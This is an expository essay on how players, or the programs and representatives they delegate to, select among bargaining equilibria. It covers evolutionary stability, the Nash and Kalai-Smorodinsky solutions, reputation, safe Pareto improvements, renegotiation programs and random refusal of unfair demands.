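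With three players, group deviations can narrow the range of possible splits. Suppose three players have 6 units to divide, and any two of them can secure up to *v* units by themselves and divide them as they like. Each pair must receive at least *v*, or it would break away. Adding these three requirements counts every player twice, so 12 must be at least 3*v*.

- If *v* is 3, no player can receive more than 3, but many divisions remain.
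- If *v* is 4, only the equal division (2, 2, 2) remains.
- If *v* is 5, every division gives some pair a reason to leave, and no strong equilibrium exists.

The alternatives available to smaller groups limit which splits are stable. In a two-player game, the only smaller group is a single player, whose alternative is the minimax payoff.

### Newcomers that recognise each other

Evolutionary game theory replaces the two reasoning players with a population. Members meet in random pairs, and strategies that earn more become more common. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group of newcomers using any other strategy earns less than the existing members. According to the *Evolutionary Game Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists at first thought this approach might solve the problem of choosing among equilibria.

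Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) shows how evolution can remove inefficient outcomes. He considers a game with several evolutionarily stable strategies that give different payoffs, and a population that plays a poor one. A newcomer carries a costless signal and checks whether others carry it too. It plays the population's usual strategy against members without the signal, so it does no worse against them. When two newcomers meet, they play the better strategy and get a higher payoff. Robson calls this the "secret handshake".

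In a program game, a program's text can serve as the signal. Suppose newcomers that submit P(0.5) make up a fraction *m* of a population whose other members always fight. A newcomer gets 2 when it fights an existing member and 5 when it shares with another newcomer, so it averages 2 + 3*m*. The existing members get 2, so the newcomers spread.

The handshake works less well against programs that punish strangers. If existing members use the copy-comparison program that yields (4, 4), they fight newcomers, who again average 2 + 3*m*. Existing members average 4 − 2*m*, so newcomers do better only if they make up more than 40% of the population. A population whose programs respond to others' behaviour is easier to displace, because newcomers can play their part in the wasteful lottery with existing members, earning 4, and then earn 5 with each other.

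None of this ranks the efficient splits. If each member is player 1 in half its meetings and player 2 in the other half, every efficient split gives an average payoff of 5, and newcomers who use a different one gain nothing by recognising each other. If the two roles belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, a move from P(0.5) to P(0.7) helps one side and hurts the other. Newcomers on the losing side would get 3 when they meet other newcomers, while their neighbours get 5.

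Starting conditions can decide the result instead. Suppose 70% of a population always fights, 20% uses P(0.5) and 10% uses P(0.7), and members take both roles equally often. The three groups' average payoffs are 2, 2.6 and 2.3, so P(0.5) spreads fastest and eventually takes over. If the shares of the two split programs were swapped, P(0.7) would take over.

Duclaux and colleagues used a rule of this kind, called *replicator dynamics*, in the simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. Under this rule, a program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Their simulations show when cooperation arises, but not how a population would divide gains that it could share unequally.

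### Comparing equilibria by what the players would lose

Huttegger and Zollman (2010), in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, point out that evolutionary stability, like other refinements, tests whether an equilibrium persists under one kind of disturbance. Many splits can pass such a test, so a theory must measure how stable each one is to choose among them.

One measure is *risk dominance*, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used in their general theory of equilibrium selection. Of two matching equilibria, the risk-dominant one has the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. At P(0.3) the losses are 1 and 5, for a product of 5, and at P(0.5) they are 3 and 3, for a product of 9, so the equal split is risk dominant. P(0.3) and P(0.7) have equal products, so neither risk-dominates the other.

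The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible outcome that maximises this same product of the players' gains over what they would get without agreement. Unlike the outcome that maximises the total payoff, it does not depend on the units used for each player's payoffs. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

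### Uncertainty about which demands are compatible

Nash also gave a reason why players in his demand game might reach this solution. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe this solution as the only limit of the game's solutions as a slight uncertainty about which demands are compatible shrinks to zero.

Suppose the players' total payoff lies between 9.9 and 10.1, with a probability density that peaks at 10 and falls linearly to zero at either end. Let *h* be the probability that the total covers both demands, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Player 1's expected gain over disagreement is then (*x*₁ − 2)*h*.

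A slightly higher demand raises the gain from agreement but makes agreement less likely. At a division near (7, 3), player 1 gains about 5 units from agreement and player 2 gains 1. Demanding 0.01 more would increase player 1's gain by 0.2% and player 2's by 1%. Either increase would reduce the chance of agreement equally, because that chance depends only on the sum of the demands. Player 2 will therefore raise its demand at a risk that player 1 would rather avoid, and the demands settle only when the two gains are equal. In this example, each player demands about 4.95, and the total covers both demands more than 99.9% of the time. The demands approach 5 as the range of uncertainty shrinks.

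Nash's method selects a single division, however, only if the chance of failure starts to rise gradually. Suppose instead that every total from 9.9 to 10.1 is equally likely, and the demands add up to 9.9. Demanding an extra 0.01 then reduces the chance of agreement by 5 percentage points, and it increases a player's gain by no more than 5% if that gain is at least 0.2. Every division that gives both players at least 0.2 units of surplus is therefore an equilibrium. Narrowing the range makes even more divisions equilibria.

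The equilibria that end in disagreement also survive, as long as both players demand at least 8.1.

The method has no effect on split programs. A player who changes *s* even slightly breaks the match and gets 2, so it cannot trade a slightly higher share for a slightly lower chance of agreement. Even among demand games, the division can depend on the rules. *Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (Anbarci and Boyd, 2011) studies a version in which bargaining may continue after incompatible demands, and connects it with a different division.

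### Conventions that rare mistakes can overturn

Players may also learn what to expect from earlier play. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), different people play the same game many times. Each player knows only some of what others did in the past and usually chooses the best reply to that, but occasionally makes a mistake.

As a simple example with split programs, suppose many player 1s and many player 2s meet in random pairs, and everyone has been submitting P(0.5).

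1. By chance, a share *p* of the player 2s submit P(0.7) by mistake.
2. A player 1 now expects a surplus of 3(1 − *p*) from P(0.5) and 5*p* from P(0.7), so it prefers P(0.7) if *p* is above 3/8.
3. Once the player 1s switch, the player 2s get 3 from P(0.7) and 2 from anything else, so they switch too.

The population moves back only if enough player 1s submit P(0.5) by mistake. A player 2 gets a surplus of 1 under P(0.7) and 3 under P(0.5), so mistakes by 25% of player 1s are enough. Leaving the equal split takes more simultaneous mistakes, by 37.5% of one side. When mistakes are very rare, leaving the equal split is therefore far less likely than leaving P(0.7), and the population spends almost all its time at the equal split. Young calls an outcome with this property *stochastically stable* and gives a general theorem for finding it.

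*Conventional Contracts* (Young 1998) applies the approach to bargains in which each side expects the other to insist on customary terms. In the long run, learning tends to select efficient contracts with payoffs near the middle of the efficient range.

### Why matching programs and demand programs can end up with different splits

The middle of a range can mean more than one thing. *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009) reports the finding in *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models* (Binmore, Samuelson and Young, 2003) that learning with random mistakes selects the Nash solution when demands only have to be compatible, and the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* when contracts must match exactly. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain.

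In fight-or-relinquish, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both (5, 5). They differ if an outside rule forbids agreements that pay player 1 more than 6. Player 1 can then gain at most 4 units, while player 2 can still gain 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player 60% of its maximum gain, or 2.4 and 3.6 units. The Nash solution still gives each player 3 units, because that split has the largest product of gains.

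| Rule for agreement | Selected payoffs without the cap | Selected payoffs with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Programs must contain the same split | 5, 5 | 4.4, 5.6 |
| Demands must be compatible | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

The cap rules out only agreements that the population would hardly ever have used, but when programs must match, it still lowers player 1's payoff by 0.6 units. This is because the easiest way to overturn a convention is then for many people on one side to mistakenly offer the other side its best possible contract. The more attractive that contract is, the fewer mistakes are needed. Under the cap, player 2's best contract still offers a surplus of nearly 6, while player 1's offers only 4.

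If the menu lists splits in steps of a tenth of a unit, player 2s abandon the equal split when about 34% of player 1s make the mistake that most favours player 2s. The split with surpluses of 2.4 and 3.6 survives until about 38% of either side make such mistakes, the highest threshold of any split on the menu.

Demand programs don't have to match, so a convention can shift in small steps. If a few player 2s ask for 0.1 more than usual, a player 1 can avoid the occasional clash by asking for 0.1 less. It does so if the chance of a clash is more than 0.1 divided by its own surplus. It therefore takes fewer mistakes to make the side with the larger surplus give way, which pushes the population towards equal surpluses. These small steps don't depend on the best contract either side could imagine, so the cap has no effect.

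### The mistakes, the population and the time needed

The result also depends on which mistakes the model allows. With matching contracts, people overturn a convention by accidentally offering terms that hurt their own side. Naidu and colleagues find this implausible. They have in mind people who depart from custom on purpose, for instance by refusing a contract that gives most of the surplus to the other side. In their model, people experiment only with contracts that would benefit them if universally adopted. Matching contracts then lead to the Nash solution when the two populations are the same size.

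Three contracts that pay (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1) illustrate the change. With ordinary mistakes, the population settles on (12, 20), where the payoffs are in the same ratio as the highest payoffs available to the two sides, 36 and 60. With intentional experiments, it settles on (5, 60), where the product of the payoffs is highest. The contracts and the matching rule are the same in both cases, but the column player's payoff triples.

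Population size matters because a small group is more likely than a large one to have an unusually high share of experimenters. Naidu and colleagues show that this favours the smaller group. In the demand version of fight-or-relinquish with twice as many player 2s as player 1s, their formula gives the split that maximises player 1's squared surplus times player 2's surplus. The surpluses are then 4 and 2, and the payoffs are (6, 4).

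The predictions also concern the very long run. Suppose split programs must match, the available splits go up in tenths of a unit, and each person has a 1% chance per round of making the one mistake that could overturn the convention. If everyone responds only to the latest round, the convention is overturned only when enough people on one side make that mistake in the same round. The table gives the average wait for this to happen.

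| People on each side | Wait to leave P(0.3) | Wait to leave P(0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 235 rounds | About 250,000 rounds |
| 100 | About 9 trillion rounds | More than 10⁴⁰ rounds |

A group of ten would soon abandon the unequal convention and keep the equal one for a long time. A group of a hundred would in practice keep whichever convention it started with. Intentional experiments slow the process further, because each side has to persuade the other to accept a worse contract, and this takes experiments by more than half of one side in the same round. These models don't cover two players who meet once and have no precedents to learn from.

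### A small chance of facing a stubborn player

Abreu and Pearce study two players who bargain over time. In each period they play a base game and may offer each other an enforceable contract for all later play. If both players are certain to be rational, every efficient and individually rational division can still occur in equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each player is a *behavioural type*, who follows a fixed bargaining strategy regardless of the payoff. Rational players have a reason to imitate such types.

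Suppose player 1 insists on 5 and player 2 on 7 in fight-or-relinquish, and both fight while they wait. Fighting gives each player 2 per period. Player 1 would get 3 by conceding, so it loses 1 for each period it waits. Player 2 would get 5 by conceding, so it loses 3. Each player gets 2 more per period if the other concedes than if it concedes itself, so each would rather hold out if the other will soon give in.

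In equilibrium, each player concedes at the rate that makes the other just willing to wait. Player 2 loses three times as much by waiting, so player 1 must concede three times as fast. A player who was likely to concede but hasn't looks more stubborn, so player 1's reputation for stubbornness also grows three times as fast. For player 2's reputation to keep pace, player 2 must have a high chance of conceding at the very start. If each player is stubborn with probability *z*, player 2 concedes at once with probability 1 − *z*^(2/3). This probability is 99% if *z* is one in a thousand, and it approaches 1 as *z* shrinks. A player who insists on 5 can therefore expect almost 5, whichever side it is on.

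Abreu and Pearce show that the same logic works with much more complicated types, including ones that respond to the other side's offers. As the chance of a behavioural type shrinks to zero, the payoffs approach those of *Nash bargaining with threats*. Each player chooses how to act during disagreement, these choices determine the disagreement payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the Nash solution divides the gains over those payoffs. In fight-or-relinquish, player 1 gets 5 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2. Fighting shifts this difference in a player's own favour, so both threaten to fight and the outcome is (5, 5). If mutual fighting paid (4, 2) instead of (2, 2), the outcome would be (6, 4).

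*A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) later developed a suggestion of Nash's into another argument for the same solution. Abreu and Pearce's 2007 argument requires time, because a player builds a reputation by refusing to concede, and a program game played once gives players no chance to wait. The 2007 argument also requires binding contracts, because without them the players could still disagree about what would follow any agreement.

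The result also depends on which stubborn types the players consider possible. Abreu and Pearce assume that behavioural types announce their strategies truthfully at the start. *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (Wolitzky 2011) drops this assumption and adds soft types, which look like the tough ones at first but give in after a random delay. A player facing an apparently tough opponent then has a reason to hold out, because the opponent may be soft. Imitating a tough type may therefore take too long to be worthwhile.

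In Wolitzky's Prisoner's Dilemma example, the efficient payoffs add to 2 and mutual defection gives each player 0. If the only behavioural type defects and insists on 1, two rational players each get 1, however unlikely the type is. If one behavioural player in *K* is tough and the rest are soft, player 1 can get any payoff between 1/*K* and 2 − 1/*K*. Fight-or-relinquish has the same structure with a surplus of 6 units. If one behavioural player in ten is tough, a player who imitates the tough type must wait until its 3 units of surplus are worth only 0.3, so every split between (2.3, 7.7) and (7.7, 2.3) is again an equilibrium.

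## When programs disagree about the split

In a program equilibrium, each player's program is a best reply to the program the other player actually submits. Two authors who write their programs separately may not know which of the many equilibria to expect, so each may prepare for a different one. When their programs belong to different equilibria, the inefficient result is called *miscoordination*. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players always cooperate in one equilibrium, while in another one of them cooperates only 70% of the time. Strategies taken from different equilibria typically do not cooperate with each other.

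### Best replies to mistaken beliefs

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé allow players to be uncertain about each other's programs. They use *subjective equilibrium*, a concept from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Each player *i* has a belief βᵢ, which gives a probability to every program the other player might submit. Two programs form a subjective equilibrium if each one maximises its owner's expected payoff under that owner's belief. The beliefs may be wrong, but if both are correct, the programs also form an ordinary program equilibrium.

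Split programs can fight each other in a subjective equilibrium. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to submit either P(0.3) or P(0.7). By the earlier calculation, player 1 does best with P(0.7) if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that player 2 will submit P(0.7) too. If player 2 thinks there is also more than a one-in-six chance that player 1 will submit P(0.3), each player submits its own favourite and the programs fight.

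The same thing can happen with less rigid programs. In DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's Scheduling Game, two people have assistants choose a meeting time, and the meeting takes place only if the assistants choose the same slot.

| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

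Each player can submit a *stubborn* program, which always chooses its owner's favourite slot. A *yielding* program also chooses its owner's favourite, unless the other program's text exactly matches the stubborn program's, in which case it chooses the other player's favourite. The yielding program is appealing because it can get its owner's best outcome and still avoids a clash with a stubborn program.

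Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit the yielding program with probability *c* and the stubborn one otherwise. The stubborn program then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3*c*. Any other program gives player 1 at most 1, because player 2 will choose Slot 2 against it. Player 1 therefore prefers the stubborn program if *c* is above 1/3. If player 2 has the same belief about player 1, both submit stubborn programs, the assistants choose Slots 1 and 2, and each player gets 0.

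Both players chose sensibly given what they believed. Either stubborn program would have formed an equilibrium with a yielding one, with payoffs of (3, 1) or (1, 3). Two yielding programs would also have clashed, because neither contains the exact text that makes the other yield.

### Changes that cannot hurt anyone

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a transformation *f* that replaces each pair of programs *p* with a new pair *f*(*p*). Whatever the original programs are, every player's payoff from *f*(*p*) must be at least as high as its payoff from *p*, and for at least one *p*, some player's payoff must be strictly higher.

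Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for players who send representatives to act for them. The players may agree to tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies, or to value the outcomes differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask when new instructions can guarantee an improvement without assuming how likely the representatives are to play one way or another. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could avoid the losses of war by holding a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

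*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes another example, the *surrogate goal*. A player gives its representative an additional, invented goal and has the representative respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against the real one. If the invented goal is slightly easier to threaten, an opponent will threaten it instead of the real one. The opponent wins the same concessions, but if it carries out the threat, it destroys nothing that the player originally cared about.

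Such changes can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the search is NP-complete under some assumptions about the representatives, so no known method is fast for all large games. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards. It gives efficient methods for some versions of the problem and shows that others are computationally hard.

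Finding one is easy in fight-or-relinquish. Whenever both programs would have fought, the players can toss a fair coin for the prize instead. Each then expects 5 rather than 2, and all other outcomes stay the same. Nobody can lose from this change as long as the programs make the same demands as before.

The players may still disagree about which improvement to choose. Player 1 would prefer a coin that favours it 70% of the time, and every split from (8, 2) to (2, 8) is a safe improvement on (2, 2). Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *selection problem*. Players who failed to agree on a split may fail to agree on an improvement for the same reason.

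A fair coin would also change what the players are willing to accept. Player 2 might have settled for 3 to avoid a fight worth 2, but has no reason to if a clash leads to a coin toss worth 5. Player 1, who hoped for 7, may therefore refuse the coin, since agreeing to it would in effect concede an even split.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé build safe improvements into the programs themselves. A *renegotiation program* contains a default program and a rule that assigns a fallback to each outcome. The fallback must be at least as good for both players as the outcome it replaces.

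1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it is not, run the default program against it and stop.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both programs' fallback rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same fallback, play this player's part in it. Otherwise, play the action that the default program chose in step 2.

Suppose both players of the Scheduling Game use the stubborn program as their default, and both fallback rules replace any clash with Slot 3. The defaults clash but the fallbacks match, so each player gets 1 instead of 0.

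A player never loses by adding a fallback if the renegotiating version of its program uses the original program as its default. This holds whatever probabilities the player assigns to the other player's programs. If the other program does not renegotiate, or has a different fallback, the new version plays as the original did. If the fallbacks match, both players do at least as well as before.

The comparison assumes each player is certain that, when the programs don't renegotiate, the other program will respond to the new version exactly as it would have responded to the default alone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé find this plausible because it would be strange to punish a program for containing a fallback that doesn't change how it treats you.

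Copy-comparison programs break the assumption even when neither player intends to punish the other. If player 2 submits plain P(0.7) and player 1 submits a renegotiating version of it, the texts differ, so player 2's program fights and player 1 gets 2 instead of 7. The yielding program in the Scheduling Game has the same problem if it looks for the exact text of the stubborn program, since a stubborn program with a fallback has different text. To satisfy the assumption, the yielding program would have to recognise the default inside the longer program and respond to that.

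### Offering a set of fallbacks

Renegotiation programs with a single fallback must still agree on that fallback. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé reduce this difficulty by letting each program list a set of outcomes that it would accept instead of a clash. If the two sets overlap, a *selection rule* picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. A conflict over the selection rule then becomes a conflict over what to put in the sets. The players must still use the same rule, but DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that the players have no reason to prefer one rule to another.

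In the Scheduling Game, player 1 could accept every outcome that gives player 2 at most 1, which includes player 1's favourite, (3, 1), and everything worse than it for both players. If player 2 is equally demanding and accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 1, the best outcome both accept is (1, 1). If player 2 also accepts (3, 1), the programs settle on it. Player 1 can therefore avoid a complete failure against a demanding opponent and still get 3 from an accommodating one.

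But a fixed set can cause problems. Suppose player 1's set contains only outcomes in which player 2 gets at most 0.5, and player 1 is considering adding (1, 1).

- If player 2 would accept only (1, 1), adding it raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 1.
- If player 2 would accept either (1, 1) or (1.5, 0.5), player 1 would have got 1.5 without the addition. With it, the selection rule may choose (1, 1), and player 1 loses half a unit.

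Player 1 would like to add (1, 1) in the first case only. It can do this because its program reads the other program's code before deciding which outcomes to accept. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call this *conditional set-valued renegotiation*. Each program has a rule that takes the other program's rule and the default outcome, and returns a set of acceptable outcomes. The programs compute both sets and apply the selection rule to the overlap. If there is no overlap, they keep the default outcome.

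### The least that renegotiation guarantees

Let *m*₁ be the lowest payoff that player 1 receives in any Pareto-efficient outcome, and define *m*₂ likewise for player 2. The pair (*m*₁, *m*₂) is the *Pareto meet minimum*, a name DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé take from Matthew Rabin's work. The efficient outcomes of the Scheduling Game run from (3, 1) to (1, 3) if the players can use a shared lottery, so its Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). This outcome is not efficient, since (3, 1) is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2.

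Rabin had shown that players who talk before a game are guaranteed at least these payoffs in bargaining problems if they know each other's strategies, but not if their beliefs may be mistaken. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé extend this guarantee to players with mistaken beliefs by giving them programs that renegotiate.

Their method adds certain outcomes to each player's set. Suppose the existing programs would end at the payoffs (*a*₁, *a*₂). Player 1 adds every outcome that gives player 2 exactly the larger of *a*₂ and *m*₂, and gives player 1 at least the larger of *a*₁ and *m*₁. These outcomes are player 1's *Pareto meet projection*. If the programs would end at (0, 0) in the Scheduling Game, player 1 adds the line of outcomes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and player 2 adds the line from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two lines meet at (1, 1).

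By Theorem 3 of their paper, if a subjective equilibrium gives a player less than its Pareto meet minimum payoff, adding these projections to both programs produces another subjective equilibrium, with the same beliefs, in which every player gets at least its own Pareto meet minimum payoff. The theorem requires three conditions besides a continuous range of actions.

- Each player is certain that a program which does not renegotiate will respond to a renegotiating program as it would to that program's default.
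- Each player is certain that if it adds its projection, the other program will not remove anything from its own set, and will add nothing except outcomes from that projection.
- The selection rule is *transitive*. If the overlap gains outcomes that both players like at least as much as the one previously selected, the new selection must be at least as good for both.

To prove the theorem, take any program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit, and let *a* be the outcome that player 1's existing program would reach against it. If player 2's set contains nothing from player 1's projection, the overlap and the outcome stay the same. Otherwise, the only outcomes added to the overlap are at least as good as *a* for both players. If the programs had already agreed on *a*, transitivity ensures that the new selection is no worse. If they had not, the new selection comes from the added outcomes,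 so it is again no worse than *a*.

Player 1 therefore never does worse by adding its projection, whichever program player 2 submits, and the same is true for player 2. If both add their projections, their sets overlap at the point where the projections cross, which gives each player at least its Pareto meet minimum. Players are guaranteed only to do no worse by adding these outcomes, so DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also assume that an indifferent player chooses the larger set.

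Player 1's projection never pays player 2 more than player 2 could get by conceding completely, unless the existing outcome already pays more. If player 1 also offered (2, 2), player 2 could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by withdrawing its acceptance of (3, 1). If player 1 offers (1, 1) instead, player 2 gains nothing by withdrawing.

### Why the guarantee goes no higher

Players at (1, 1) in the Scheduling Game could still gain two units between them, but DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that further rounds of renegotiation need not take them to an efficient outcome. In bargaining problems with a continuous range of feasible outcomes, a subjective equilibrium can end as close as desired to the Pareto meet minimum. This is true for any fixed number of rounds, even if both players gain something in every round.

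Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to become more generous each round and to accept (2.99, 1.01) at the end. Player 1 then sees no reason to offer player 2 more than 1.01. If player 2 expects the same of player 1, it offers player 1 no more than 1.01 either. The programs make tiny concessions in every round, totaling 0.01 each, and finish at (1.01, 1.01), although each player expected to get 2.99.

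### When the guarantee is worth having

In the Scheduling Game, the Pareto meet minimum raises player 1's guarantee from its minimax payoff of 3/7 to 1. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/7 by choosing Slot 1 with probability 1/7 and each of the other slots with probability 3/7, which gives player 1 the same expected payoff from every slot. If the players clash, each gets 0.

The guarantee can help even when it is no higher than the minimax payoff. A plain-language summary of the theorem imagines two countries dividing a territory worth 100. If they fail to agree, they go to war and each lose 50. An efficient agreement may give one country nothing, so the Pareto meet minimum guarantees each country only 0. If a country can always give up the whole territory, its minimax payoff is also 0. But the guarantee still prevents the countries from each losing 50 when they make incompatible demands.

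| Game | Each player's payoff after a clash | Minimax payoff | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0 | 3/7 | 1 |
| War over territory | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fight-or-relinquish | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In fight-or-relinquish, the guarantee adds nothing. The efficient outcomes run from (10, 0) to (0, 10), including splits that give one player less than fighting would, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0). A clash already pays (2, 2). Player 1's projection from that point contains the payoffs from (2, 2) to (8, 2), and player 2's contains those from (2, 2) to (2, 8). They cross only at (2, 2), so the players still lose all 6 units of surplus. Counting only the individually rational splits would raise the Pareto meet minimum to (2, 2), the same as a clash.

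The benefit of renegotiation depends on whether a clash is worse for a player than that player's least favourable efficient outcome. If an outside rule allowed only splits between (7, 3) and (3, 7), the Pareto meet minimum of fight-or-relinquish would be (3, 3), and renegotiation would save each player one unit.

### Whether a fallback invites harder bargaining

The theorem's second condition is that nobody will respond to a player's added fallbacks by bargaining harder. The original argument for this condition was that the other player has nothing to gain from doing so. According to the *Update for readers*, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this reasoning is "pretty questionable" given how the paper defines the added fallbacks.

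The Scheduling Game illustrates the difficulty. Suppose player 1 insists on Slot 1. Player 2 gets 1 if it concedes. Without a fallback, insisting on Slot 2 gives player 2 a payoff of 3 if player 1 gives way and 0 otherwise, so player 2 should insist only if it thinks the chance of player 1 giving way is more than one third. If player 1 offers the fallback (1, 1) to every renegotiating program, player 2 gets 1 even when player 1 holds firm. Even a 1% chance that player 1 will give way then makes insisting better than conceding, with an expected payoff of 1.02. If player 2 insists and player 1 holds firm, player 1 gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have received if player 2 had conceded.

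The proposed repair is for player 1's program to offer the fallback of (1, 1) only if player 2's program bargains no harder than it would have without the offer. If player 2's program bargains harder because of the fallback, it loses the fallback and gets 0. DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward but still needs a formal check. The repair also requires player 1's program to verify what player 2's program would have done against a different opponent, as well as what it does.

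DiGiovanni raises a further objection, which he credits to James Faville and Finnveden. A player may decide how hard to bargain based on a crude feature of the other program, such as whether it renegotiates at all, perhaps because the player fears that a more detailed response could be exploited. A player who refuses to renegotiate could then bargain harder against every program that does, and a carefully worded condition inside one of those programs would not protect its owner.

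Even if neither side punishes the other, both may demand more at the start because they expect the fallback to soften any clash. If players in the Scheduling Game can only insist on their own favourite slot or accept the other's, then in the randomised equilibrium without a fallback, each insists three-quarters of the time and gets 0.75 on average. With a fallback of (1, 1), insisting is never worse than accepting, so both may insist every time. They would then always clash, but each would get 1, which is more than the earlier average of 0.75. However, a player whose opponent had been yielding would have preferred no fallback.

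DiGiovanni describes two tests that a wary opponent might apply before agreeing to renegotiate. A player passes the first, *participation independence*, if it makes the same demands as it would have made had the opponent not taken part. Players who submit their programs at the same time always pass this test, provided their programs make the same demands with and without renegotiation. The second test, *foreknowledge independence*, is harder to pass. It requires the player to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the opponent would not take part. A player who demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a fallback, passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers have not settled which test an opponent should use. The theorem covers only simultaneous submission, so it does not address a player who commits first to avoid renegotiation.

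### Accepting unfair demands only some of the time

The Pareto meet minimum protects players without relying on any idea of fairness. Another approach starts from each player's idea of fairness and aims to preserve some of the gains from cooperation when those ideas differ. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that a player should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the bargain the player considers fair.

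He illustrates this with a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which constant defection gives (8, 8) and constant cooperation gives (12, 12). Suppose player 1 considers (12, 12) fair, while player 2 sincerely considers (11, 13) fair. If player 1 accepts (11, 13), it rewards player 2's self-serving view with 13 instead of 12. Player 1 can safely accept (10, 11), because player 2 then gets less than 12. Player 2 can safely accept it too, because player 1 gets less than 11, which player 2 considers player 1's fair share. Both players prefer (10, 11) to (8, 8).

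Yudkowsky suggests that each player prepare a descending series of such bargains, for example (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and settle on one that both series allow. A player can get a similar effect by refusing unfair offers at random. A comment on *A case for fairness-enforcing irrational behavior* describes setting the chance of refusal high enough that the proposer's expected payoff falls as its offer becomes less fair.

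In fight-or-relinquish, suppose player 1 considers (5, 5) fair and player 2 demands 7. Let player 1 accept with probability *a*, using a shared signal so that both programs know when to fight. Player 2 expects

7*a* + 2(1 − *a*) = 2 + 5*a*.

This equals 5 when *a* is 0.6. If player 1 accepts with a probability just under 0.6, player 2 expects slightly less than 5 and would do better asking for an equal split. To make any demand *d* above 5 worse for player 2 than an equal split, player 1 must accept it with a probability below 3/(*d* − 2). The table gives the payoffs at that limit.

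| Player 2 demands | Limit on the chance of acceptance | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 75% | 3.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 60% | 2.6 | 5 |
| 8 | 50% | 2 | 5 |

If player 2 demands 7 anyway, the players fight about 40% of the time and lose an average of 2.4 of their 6 units of surplus. Player 1 loses only 0.4 units of this on average, because fighting gives it 2 instead of the 3 it would get by accepting. Player 2 loses about 2 units. Refusing every unfair demand would deter player 2 more strongly, but would leave both with 2 if player 2 still demanded 7.

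The limit does not depend on the units of either player's payoffs, but it assumes that player 2 has only one attempt. A player who could repeat a refused demand until it was accepted would eventually get 7. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a buyer who can take the same offer to the shop next door.

Player 2 must also expect to meet this policy. A comment under Yudkowsky's post describes a population in which a few members accept exploitative bargains. If 10% of player 2's possible opponents accept any demand, the others must lower their chance of accepting a demand for 7 to about 55% to keep that demand unprofitable. If 60% accept any demand, demanding 7 earns 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5 even when everyone else always refuses, so refusal can no longer make the demand worse than an equal split.

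Readers of the forum version of DiGiovanni's agenda, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that capable players would solve the problem of fairness with a policy like random refusal, because nobody gains by threatening a player who is known to follow it. The reply was that the other player may have chosen its threat while expecting a different policy. That mistake is possible in a subjective equilibrium, and random refusal then limits the damage but does not prevent it.

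### What happens when both sides refuse

Both players may sincerely disagree about what is fair and use random refusal against each other. Suppose player 1 considers (5, 5) fair, player 2 considers (3, 7) fair, and a coin flip decides whose proposal the programs consider. When player 2's proposal is chosen, player 1 accepts about 60% of the time, for expected payoffs of (2.6, 5). When player 1's proposal is chosen, player 2 accepts at most a third of the time, so that player 1 expects no more than the 3 units player 2 considers fair. At that limit, the expected payoffs are (3, 3). The players average (2.8, 4) across the two cases, capturing less than half of the surplus.

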